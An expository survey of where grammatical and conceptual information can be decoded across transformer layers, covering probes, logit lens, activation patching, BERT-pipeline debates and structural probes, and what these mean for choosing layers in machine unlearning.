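# How linguistic and conceptual information is distributed across transformer layers, and what this means for unlearning

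## Layers, hidden states and how researchers read them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models, processes text through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. It then outputs a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. Since 2019, researchers have run many experiments to find where in the stack information is available about word forms, grammar, facts about the world, and abstract concepts such as truth. The results are useful for unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. They suggest at which depth to remove a given kind of knowledge. Whether that is the right place depends on what it means for knowledge to be at a certain depth, and so on how a transformer passes information along.

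A layer means one transformer block, which consists of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Layers are numbered from the input upward. Depth means a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 12 of 48 and layer 20 of 80 are both at depth 0.25.

### One sentence through the stack

To continue the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an article on a browser tool for inspecting models, mentions that Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table it learned in training. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the table has 50,257 entries and each vector has 1,600 numbers. At this stage the vector for "is" is the same in every sentence,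 apart from any information about its position.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it can access and outputs a weighted sum of vectors from those positions (Xiao and Zhu, 2023, *Introduction to Transformers*). A large weight on the last piece of "Colosseum" would bring information about the landmark to the position of "in". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

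Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token position after layer l, while a_l is the attention output and m_l the MLP output. (The MLP acts second, so its input already includes a_l.) Written out from the start, the hidden state is one long sum:

h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_l + m_l)

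where h_0 is the original token vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores to probabilities. "Rome" comes from the hidden state at "in", the last position.

The equation holds for most current models because they normalize only the copy of the stream that each part takes as input. The original 2017 transformer and BERT, the model used in much of the early research, normalize the stream itself after every addition, so for them the equation holds only up to a rescaling at each step.

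### Why information persists

The sum at layer 30 still includes whatever layer 5 added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, state that information added by a layer stays in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares the network to a program in which each layer can access the values that all earlier layers have set.

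Suppose a researcher can tell from the hidden states at layer 12 whether a noun is plural. Layer 3 may have written that information, with layers 4 to 11 leaving it in place, and layers 13 to 20 probably carry it too. "Layer 12 encodes grammatical number" would then be true, but we would learn very little about layer 12 from it. A layer's own contribution is h_l − h_(l−1), whereas probing studies mostly use h_l itself, which contains everything accumulated so far.

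A layer can cancel information already in the stream by adding its negative, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in saying that the additive structure ensures that information is preserved. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Removing information would be useful because the stream is crowded. By their count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the MLPs so far have had about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Even a term that no layer cancels may become hard to pick out once much larger terms have been added.

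### Encoders and decoders

The model in the Colosseum example is a decoder. Decoders, which include the GPT and Llama models, predict the next token, and a mask prevents attention at each position from using later positions. The hidden state at "Colosseum" therefore contains no information from the later words "is in" at any layer.

BERT is an encoder with 12 layers in its smaller standard version. Its attention runs in both directions, so the state at "Colosseum" can draw on the whole sentence. In training, some words in each sentence are hidden, and BERT has to predict them from the words on both sides. Comparing BERT with a decoder layer by layer is awkward because a decoder's top layers have to produce the token after a position, while BERT's have to produce the token at that position. A finding about "late layers" in one may therefore have no counterpart in the other.

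### Three ways to read a layer

A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property of the text. To test for part of speech, a researcher runs the model on sentences whose words are already labelled, saves the hidden states at one layer, trains the probe on them, and measures its accuracy on new sentences. The model does not change. Repeating this at each layer shows how the probe's accuracy varies with depth. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's final hidden states to sort words into 12 parts of speech. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class.

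A probe's high accuracy can come from the probe itself as much as from the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They give each word a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing, and subtract its score on this task from its score on the real one. The gap tends to be wide for linear probes but often isn't for more complex ones, which suggests that some of the complex probes' success is memorization. Belinkov also reports that probes can extract a good deal of information from randomized versions of a model, so raw accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Subject to these cautions, probe accuracy across layers is the main evidence that grammar becomes available at lower layers than meaning. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, also found this pattern by measuring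 how unusual the hidden states of anomalous sentences were.

The logit lens needs no extra training. It applies the model's own final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. The blog post that introduced it, *interpreting GPT*, shows GPT-2 processing the phrase "We train GPT-3, an aut". The intermediate layers yield "oreceptor" as the continuation, and only later layers yield "oregressive". Lincroft and colleagues report that in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at "Tower" has "France" as its top token and "Paris" as its third.

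The logit lens works because the additive design tends to keep vectors in the same coordinate system from layer to layer. A model could rotate all its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, but the lens would then return nonsense. Some real models come close to this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top result in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The paper's tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. When the logit lens fails to find a fact at some layer, this is therefore weak evidence that the fact is absent, since it may be there in a form that resembles no next token.

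Activation patching changes a model's hidden states, while the other two methods only observe them. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, and saves a hidden state. They then run the model on a target prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", and replace the hidden state at the same layer with the saved one. When Lincroft and colleagues did this with the layer-20 state at "Tower", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

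The difference between the two prompts and the direction of the patch determine what a patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" into the same prompt finds the parts that deal with language. Putting a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and putting a state from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, because some models have backup components that take over when the usual one fails. In one case they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

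Patching a whole hidden state also carries over everything earlier layers added to it. The switch to "Paris" at layer 20 shows that the relevant information was present by then and that later layers depended on it, but any of the first twenty layers could have supplied it.

### Distances, directions and dimensions

Some experiments on layers measure the hidden states directly, without training a probe. Researchers run a model on thousands of sentences and save the hidden states at one layer. Each hidden state is a vector, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. "Geometry" refers to the shape of the cloud these points form.

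The most common measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 although the second is twice as long, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0 although they are equally long. When a layer's contribution is compared with the stream it is added to, a positive value means that the layer strengthens what is there, a value near 0 means that it writes in a new direction, and a negative value means that it partly cancels the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that this value shifts abruptly at the middle of the network in Llama 3.1 70B.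 Near the same point, the contributions become much smaller relative to the stream, and they stay small until the last few layers.

The distance between words with similar meanings is usually small. A direction can correspond to a concept such as toxicity, if moving along it leads from polite sentences to toxic ones. The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of independent directions in which it varies around any one point. A cloud in a 1,600-dimensional space may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, just as a crumpled sheet of paper occupies a three-dimensional room but an ant on it can move in only two dimensions.

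Single coordinates are of less interest because they have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation would change the 400th number in a hidden state, for example, but preserve distances and angles.

### Decodable, used, removable

Researchers used probing widely between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in hidden states. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still warn readers to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. One could make at least three claims about information at a given layer, and none of them implies the next. The information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden states there. The model uses it there if altering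 it at that layer changes the output. It is removable there if changing the layer leaves the model no way to access it.

Elazar and colleagues showed that a probe can decode information from BERT's hidden states that BERT doesn't use to predict words. To erase a property from the hidden states, they trained a linear classifier for it, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than guessing the most common class. Then they tested how well BERT could still predict words. A probe on the final hidden states could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Erasing this information left word prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech cut it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only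 to 90%.

The erasure method was less precise than it seemed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six tests, and in two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. For a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the old method had applied 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, which left little information of any kind. Two newer methods needed only 45 projections. With these, word prediction fell from 94% to 65% or 71%, while random removal of the same size barely affected it. This strengthens the evidence that BERT uses part of speech. The phrase-boundary result still rests on the 2020 experiment because the data needed to repeat it were unavailable, and it concerns only the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and erased phrase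 boundaries at layers 5 to 7, prediction did get somewhat worse.

They also tested whether later layers could recover an erased property. When the words were visible, erasing part of speech at one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in the layers above by only 6 to 13 points, while erasing it in the upper part of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and the later layers presumably rebuilt the property from what remained. When the words were hidden, the pattern reversed, and erasure at layer 2 did lasting damage. So even for one property in one model, whether a layer is a good place to remove it depends on the input. These experiments also filtered hidden states while the model ran and did not change its weights, which is a milder operation than unlearning.

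### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data, without retraining it from scratch. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, such as a person's private records or a copyrighted book, and the retain set is data on which behaviour should stay the same. The standard of success is an oracle model, trained in the same way but without the forget set. Training an oracle takes about as much compute as training the original, so outside small experiments there is usually none to compare with. Many unlearning methods alter the hidden states at one chosen layer, the target layer, though the weights that change may belong to other layers. Suppose a probe can decode the location of the Colosseum at every layer from 15 to 60 of some model. This result alone gives no reason to prefer one of these layers as the target.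 After a change at layer 15, later layers might still be able to rebuild the answer from what remains, as BERT's did with part of speech. A change at layer 60 might suppress the answer but leave the fact readable at layers 15 to 59.

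## Where grammar and meaning can be decoded, from BERT to current models

Before neural networks, natural language processing (NLP) programs usually analysed text in stages. The first stage labelled each word's part of speech, and the next used those labels to work out the grammatical structure. Later stages found names, determined who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to the things they stood for. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that BERT's layers make the same kinds of information available in roughly the same order. If so, a layer's depth indicates what kind of information to expect there, which would be useful when choosing a layer for unlearning.

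### Edge probing

Edge probing, the method behind the claim, turns every task into labelling one or two spans of a sentence, so the same probe design can be used for all of them. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the probe should use the hidden states for "brand" to label it a noun, and those for "Disney" to label it an organization. Given the hidden states for both "Disney" and "it", the probe should predict that the two words refer to the same thing, which linguists call coreference.

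Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. In one, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all L layers:

h_mix = s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + … + s_L h_L

The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the probe learns them along with its other parameters. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s_l

Suppose a model has three layers and, leaving h_0 aside, the probe learns weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The centre of gravity is then 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.1, just above layer 2. This number can mislead when the weights are spread out, because it is 2.0 whether all the weight is on layer 2 or split equally across the three layers. The researchers therefore also measured how far the weights were from uniform.

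The other measure, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. Probe P_l receives a mixture of layers 0 to l only, so the gain from adding layer l is

Δ_l = score(P_l) − score(P_(l−1))

and the expected layer weights each layer by its gain:

expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

If the three-layer model scores 70 with h_0 alone and then 82, 88 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added to the mixture, the gains are 12, 6 and 2, and the expected layer is (1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 1.5. Gains can also be negative, and a negative gain near the top lowers the expected layer. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies of BERT, notes that in five of the eight tasks some layers, typically the final ones, lowered the score.

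In the 24-layer version of BERT, the expected layer was 3.4 for part of speech, 3.8 for phrase type, 4.6 for named entities, 5.7 for grammatical dependencies, 6.5 for semantic roles (who did what to whom) and 9.5 for coreference. For two more tasks that depend on meaning, it was 9.4 (classifying the relation between two nouns) and 9.9 (predicting "proto-roles", such as whether a participant was aware of the event).

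The centres of gravity only partly match this. Part of speech is again lowest, at 11.7, and coreference highest, at 15.8. The other six tasks lie between 12.7 and 13.8, with noun relations and proto-roles below both phrase type and dependencies. Their learned weights were close to uniform, and perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of 12. Tenney and colleagues interpreted the results to mean that grammatical information can be localized, while information about meaning is spread across the whole model. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model is a pipeline in which meaning has its own layers at the top.

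The order is also an average over many examples, and single sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", by layer 2 or 3 the probes label "toronto" as the thing acted on. Its entity label changes from place to organization only in layers 3 to 7, presumably because what someone beats in the playoffs is a team. The semantic role therefore comes before the entity type. The sentence "china today blacked out a cnn interview" fits the average order better. The part of speech of "today" changes from common to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its entity label changes from date to organization in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, the probes begin to label the organization as possibly the one acting.

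### Ten tasks, layer by layer

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained a separate probe on each layer of the 12-layer BERT. They similarly concluded that the lower layers hold mostly surface features such as sentence length, the middle layers syntax, and the upper layers meaning. Each probe received one hidden state per sentence, taken at the marker that begins every BERT input, where attention can gather information from all the words. The table gives the layer where probes did best on each of the ten tasks.

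| What the probe predicts | Category | Best layer | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
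| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Tense | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| A randomly replaced noun or verb | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Rogers and colleagues call the conclusion surprising because only one of the semantic tasks did best at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. They are right about the peaks, since the syntactic tasks do best at layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic tasks. But "considerably" is too strong. Those three tasks lose about 4 points between their best layer and the last, compared with 27 for sentence length and 7 or 8 for two of the syntactic tasks. One could also dispute the categories, since English marks number and tense largely through word endings, and many linguists would count both as grammar.

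The clearest contrast in the table is between surface features and everything else. Jawahar and colleagues ran the same probes on an untrained BERT with random weights. At layer 12, these probes predicted sentence length with 91% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for the trained model, so training causes the loss of this information at the top. They suggest that the trained model stores more complex information in its place. Accuracy for word content falls to 42.8% at layer 11 and then recovers to 49.1% at layer 12. This fits a finding cited in the survey that models trained like BERT lose a token's identity in the earlier layers as they take in context, and recreate it later. BERT needs that identity again because it has to output a word for the same position.

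The evidence conflicts on which layers best capture phrase types. Jawahar and colleagues grouped the hidden states of 3,000 labelled phrases and 500 other spans into ten clusters without using the labels, and measured how well the clusters matched the phrase types. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.38 at layer 1 and no more than 0.19 from layer 7 upward. But a third study from 2019, by Liu and colleagues, found that both phrase labelling and part-of-speech tagging worked best in the middle layers. Rogers and colleagues note that the studies used different sets of tasks. The methods may also explain part of the conflict, since a trained probe can find a property along a few directions that a clustering algorithm would overlook.

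Another of their experiments suggests that a task need not have a layer of its own. A probe had to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and its verb, which makes it what linguists call an attractor. Without attractors, the probe was right 91% of the time at layer 1 and 96% at layer 8, its best layer. With one attractor, accuracy was 40% at layer 1 and 76% at layer 8. With four, the best layer was 9, at 49%. The choice of layer hardly matters for easy sentences, but the lower layers fail on hard ones, so the average depth of "agreement" depends on how many hard sentences the test contains.

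### Distance within the sentence

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, raised this as an objection to the whole pipeline. They reproduced the 2019 results with seven of the tasks on the 12-layer BERT, but attributed much of the order to distance. For each example, they defined the context length as the distance between the first and last word that the label depends on. This is short for a name such as "New York City", while a pronoun and the noun it stands for may be twenty words apart. As they added examples with longer context lengths to the test data, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and noun relations.

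Differences in context length can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 over short distances and 6 over long ones, while named entities have expected layers of 4 and 7. Dependencies then come earlier at both distances. But if 80% of the dependency examples and only 10% of the named-entity examples are long, the averages are about 5.4 for dependencies and 4.3 for named entities, so dependencies appear to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, in real data. Named entities had the higher expected layer in every range of context lengths, but dependencies had the higher one when long dependencies were compared with short named entities.

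They then gave both tasks in each pair the same distribution of context lengths and measured how the gap between the tasks' expected layers changed. For one pair, the gap changed by 1.24 layers and became more than 50 times as large, while for another it shrank by 86%. By freely choosing the distribution for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

That number is less damaging than it sounds, because seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings and no choice of examples can produce about 96% of them. Some pairs, such as semantic roles and coreference, kept the same order throughout. Defenders of the pipeline could also argue that distance is part of what makes a task semantic, since coreference links distant words more often than part of speech does. In that case the average order still holds for ordinary text, but it would be a poor guide to where the model handles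 the particular examples in a forget set.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined both 2019 studies in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the separation into levels "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their own probe, GridLoc, which also takes into account token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found regularities stronger than those across layers. They accept that BERT's structure reflects linguistic structure, but dispute layer depth as the explanation. Random seeds matter for results like those in the table. Accuracy for tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so another training run of the probe might well reverse the differences that make layer 9 look best.

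### What the probe itself contributes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control with random labels, which measures how much a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang tested it on ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers instead of transformer blocks. Each word in their data had one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and they drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random tags its selectivity.

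A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, which the probe had to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, gave no consistent improvement. Selectivity was worse for grammatical dependencies. The control task for these randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The 1,000-unit probe scored 93.0% on these arbitrary rules, slightly higher than its 92.3% on real dependencies.

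Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers matters most for the pipeline. Part-of-speech accuracy was higher at the first layer than at the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but selectivity was lower (26.0 compared with 31.4). They suggest that probes can identify words more easily at the first layer, and knowing the word is usually enough to guess its part of speech. Word identity fades with depth in BERT too, so probes could do well on part of speech at its low layers just by identifying the word.

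Unlike the centre of gravity and the layer-by-layer accuracies, the expected layer has some protection against this problem. Every probe used to compute it can use h_0, the original token vector, so the word's identity is available from the start and the measure counts only what later layers add.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best solution is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that uses a trained prompt to get labels from the language model itself. The probe reached 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its part-of-speech accuracy, which made it look like the least selective probe in the paper, although other tests had shown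 the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a hidden state can't encode random labels. A state that identifies the word does contain enough information to look up its label, however arbitrary the label is.

One alternative is to penalize the probe for its complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits, so researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity first. Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would let the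 model answer correctly when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning do this more often, so a probe could succeed by using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers of interest outperform it.

Layers can also be compared without labels, which leaves nothing for a probe to memorize. In his 2022 thesis, Li fitted a Gaussian distribution to each layer's hidden states for ordinary text, for which about 1,000 sentences were enough, and then calculated how improbable the states of anomalous sentences were. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, grammatical errors generally stood out at lower layers than violations of meaning, and violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. The lowest layers reacted mainly to rare words. These results support the average order from grammar to meaning without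 relying on probes, although distance within the sentence could still partly explain it.

None of these remedies shows that BERT uses the information a probe finds. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that observing a pattern does not tell us how it is used. Elazar and colleagues tested this directly with amnesic probing, and their results match the probing curves only loosely. At its final layer, BERT still depended on part of speech, which the pipeline account places in much earlier layers, but it hardly depended on phrase boundaries.

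### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns BERT, whose larger version has 340 million parameters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for two easily confused properties, lexeme and inflection. A lexeme is the dictionary word behind different forms, such as "walk" and "walked". An inflection is a grammatical form that different words can share, such as the past tense in "walked" and "jumped". A model could keep information about one property and lose information about the other.

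The sentences came from grammatically annotated corpora in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Li and Subramani took the hidden state of each word's last token at every layer and trained a linear probe and a neural network with 64 hidden units on these states. They tested 19 models on English. For the other languages, they used models whose training data included the language, namely several Qwen2.5 models, the multilingual mT5 and small models trained on one language each.

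Inflection stayed decodable at every depth. The linear probe's accuracy was close to 90% or higher throughout in English and at most depths in the other languages, except Turkish, where it stayed between 80% and 90%. Lexeme accuracy in English started between 80% and 100% and fell with depth. The fall was steepest in encoders such as BERT, while decoders with more than 5 billion parameters kept more of the information in their deeper layers. Lexeme accuracy fell far more in Turkish, from 95% to 25%, whereas in Russian and Chinese it was still 60% to 80% in the later layers. The neural-network probe gave similar curves, usually slightly higher.

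The flat curve for inflection is hard to reconcile with the idea that each kind of information has its own level. Past tense and plural are grammatical properties, yet a linear probe can decode them from every layer of these models. They are probably available early because the word form itself usually marks them, and later layers don't remove them.

The lexeme curve calls for more caution. Its selectivity was close to zero at all depths, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. Li and Subramani infer that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has exploited spurious features. For lexemes, though, the control task is almost the same as the real one. In both, the probe has to recognize a word form and recall its label, but "walk" and "walked" share a label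 in the real task and have unrelated labels in the control. If a hidden state perfectly identified every word form, a probe could score high on both tasks, and selectivity would be near zero. The result therefore counts against a special representation of the dictionary word beyond its forms, but it doesn't show that information about the word is absent. Lexemes are also harder to predict than inflections, as Li and Subramani acknowledge, because there are far more of them to choose from and rare words account for most of the errors.

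The researchers trained probes on the output of attention alone as well as on the residual stream. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was about 20 to 40% from attention outputs and 60 to 90% from the stream. A probe at a middle layer therefore often finds information that the stream has carried up from earlier layers, as one would expect from its additive design. The researchers also probed earlier training checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Inflection was decodable almost from the start and changed little afterwards, while lexeme accuracy tended to decline as training went on. These models therefore learn the fading of word identity, much like the loss of sentence-length information in BERT, which occurred in the trained model but not in the untrained one.

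Li and Subramani's third result is that they could usually change a word's inflection by adding the average difference between, say, "-ing" forms and "-ed" forms to a hidden state. However, they judged success by their own linear probe at the same layer, and a large enough shift along a direction that separates two classes will nearly always flip a linear classifier, whether or not the shift affects the rest of the model. The experiment confirms that inflection varies along a small number of directions, but it does not show whether the model would then write "jumping" instead of "jumped".

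### Where 56 studies found syntax

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models that had appeared by the end of July 2025. In 56 of them, probing results indicated where syntactic information was easiest to detect, most often in the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues stress that these studies typically describe syntax as encoded more strongly in those layers, not only there. They favour describing the processing as a gradual, overlapping transformation across layers rather than a strict pipeline with separate modules. The structural probe, which recovers whole syntax trees from BERT's hidden states, also works best in the middle layers.

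The evidence from the 56 studies is only partly independent. Across the whole review, BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. The review also notes that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective and varies between studies, so a result at depth 0.6 could be assigned to either group. The study count therefore supports the claim that English syntax is most decodable in the middle layers of BERT-like encoders, but it is much weaker evidence about a decoder with 80 layers.

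In the review, 85% of 147 probing studies succeeded in recovering syntactic information, and the rate hardly varied from one grammatical phenomenon to another. In behavioural tests on a standard English benchmark, by contrast, models' median accuracies are above 85% for agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as the scope of quantifiers. If probes succeed about equally often where a model is competent and where it isn't, their success is weak evidence of what the model can do with the information. Only 19% of the reviewed work tested this by intervening on a model, for instance by altering hidden states or removing layers.

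The pipeline holds only as an average ordering. Probes tend to need fewer layers for part of speech than for coreference, with a gap of about six of BERT's 24 layers when measured by the gain from each added layer. Between those two tasks, the ranges overlap widely. The order of some pairs of tasks depends on how far apart the relevant words are, and Jawahar and colleagues' table shows no clear division between syntactic and semantic tasks. Surface information such as word identity fades with depth, but how fast depends on the architecture and the language, and inflection barely fades at all. A researcher trying to remove grammatical information from a model could reasonably look at the middle layers first, but should expect to find much of the same information below and above them.

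## Syntax trees as distances between word vectors

The probes described so far predict labels, such as a part of speech or a phrase type. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested the stricter idea that a sentence's hidden states, viewed as points in space, form the shape of its whole grammatical tree.

In a dependency tree, every word except the root is linked to its head, the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on the root, "barked". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "the" and "barked" are 2 apart. Words can be close in the sentence but far apart in the tree. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". Here "store" is next to "was" in the sentence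 but four links away in the tree, while "chef", the subject of "was", is one link away.

### Learning the distances

Let h_i be the hidden state of the i-th word at one fixed layer. The probe is a matrix B, the same for all sentences, chosen so that

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ d(i, j)

where d(i, j) is the tree distance. Hidden states contain much besides syntax, and multiplying by B can discard the rest. Hewitt and Manning trained B on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper sentences, by minimizing

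Σ_s (1 / n_s²) Σ_(i,j) | d(i, j) − |B(h_i − h_j)|² |

where n_s is the number of words in sentence s. A sentence has n_s² pairs of words, so without the division long sentences would dominate.

Suppose B moves the words of "the dog barked" to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which match the tree distances exactly. A real probe might give 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9. The errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and with each pair counted in both orders, the sentence adds 1.2 / 9 ≈ 0.13 to the total.

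Exact distances would determine the tree, since only one undirected tree fits any set of tree distances, as Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. When the distances are inexact, the researchers take the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. In the example, this tree correctly links "the" to "dog" and "dog" to "barked" despite the errors in the distances.

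The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true links that the predicted tree contains. A rank correlation between true and predicted distances also includes word pairs that are far apart. A second probe, with its own matrix, fits |B h_i|² to the number of links between word i and the root. The word with the smallest value is the predicted root.

| Hidden states or baseline | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Root-distance correlation |
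|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same vectors averaged with their neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT, 12 layers, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
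| BERT, 24 layers, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT, 24 layers, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The first baseline shows that almost half of all links join neighbouring words. The untrained recurrent layer mixes information between words randomly and still scores 60%, so what BERT has learned accounts for roughly 23 of its 82.5 points. That is still a large gain for a probe that can only stretch, rotate and flatten the space.

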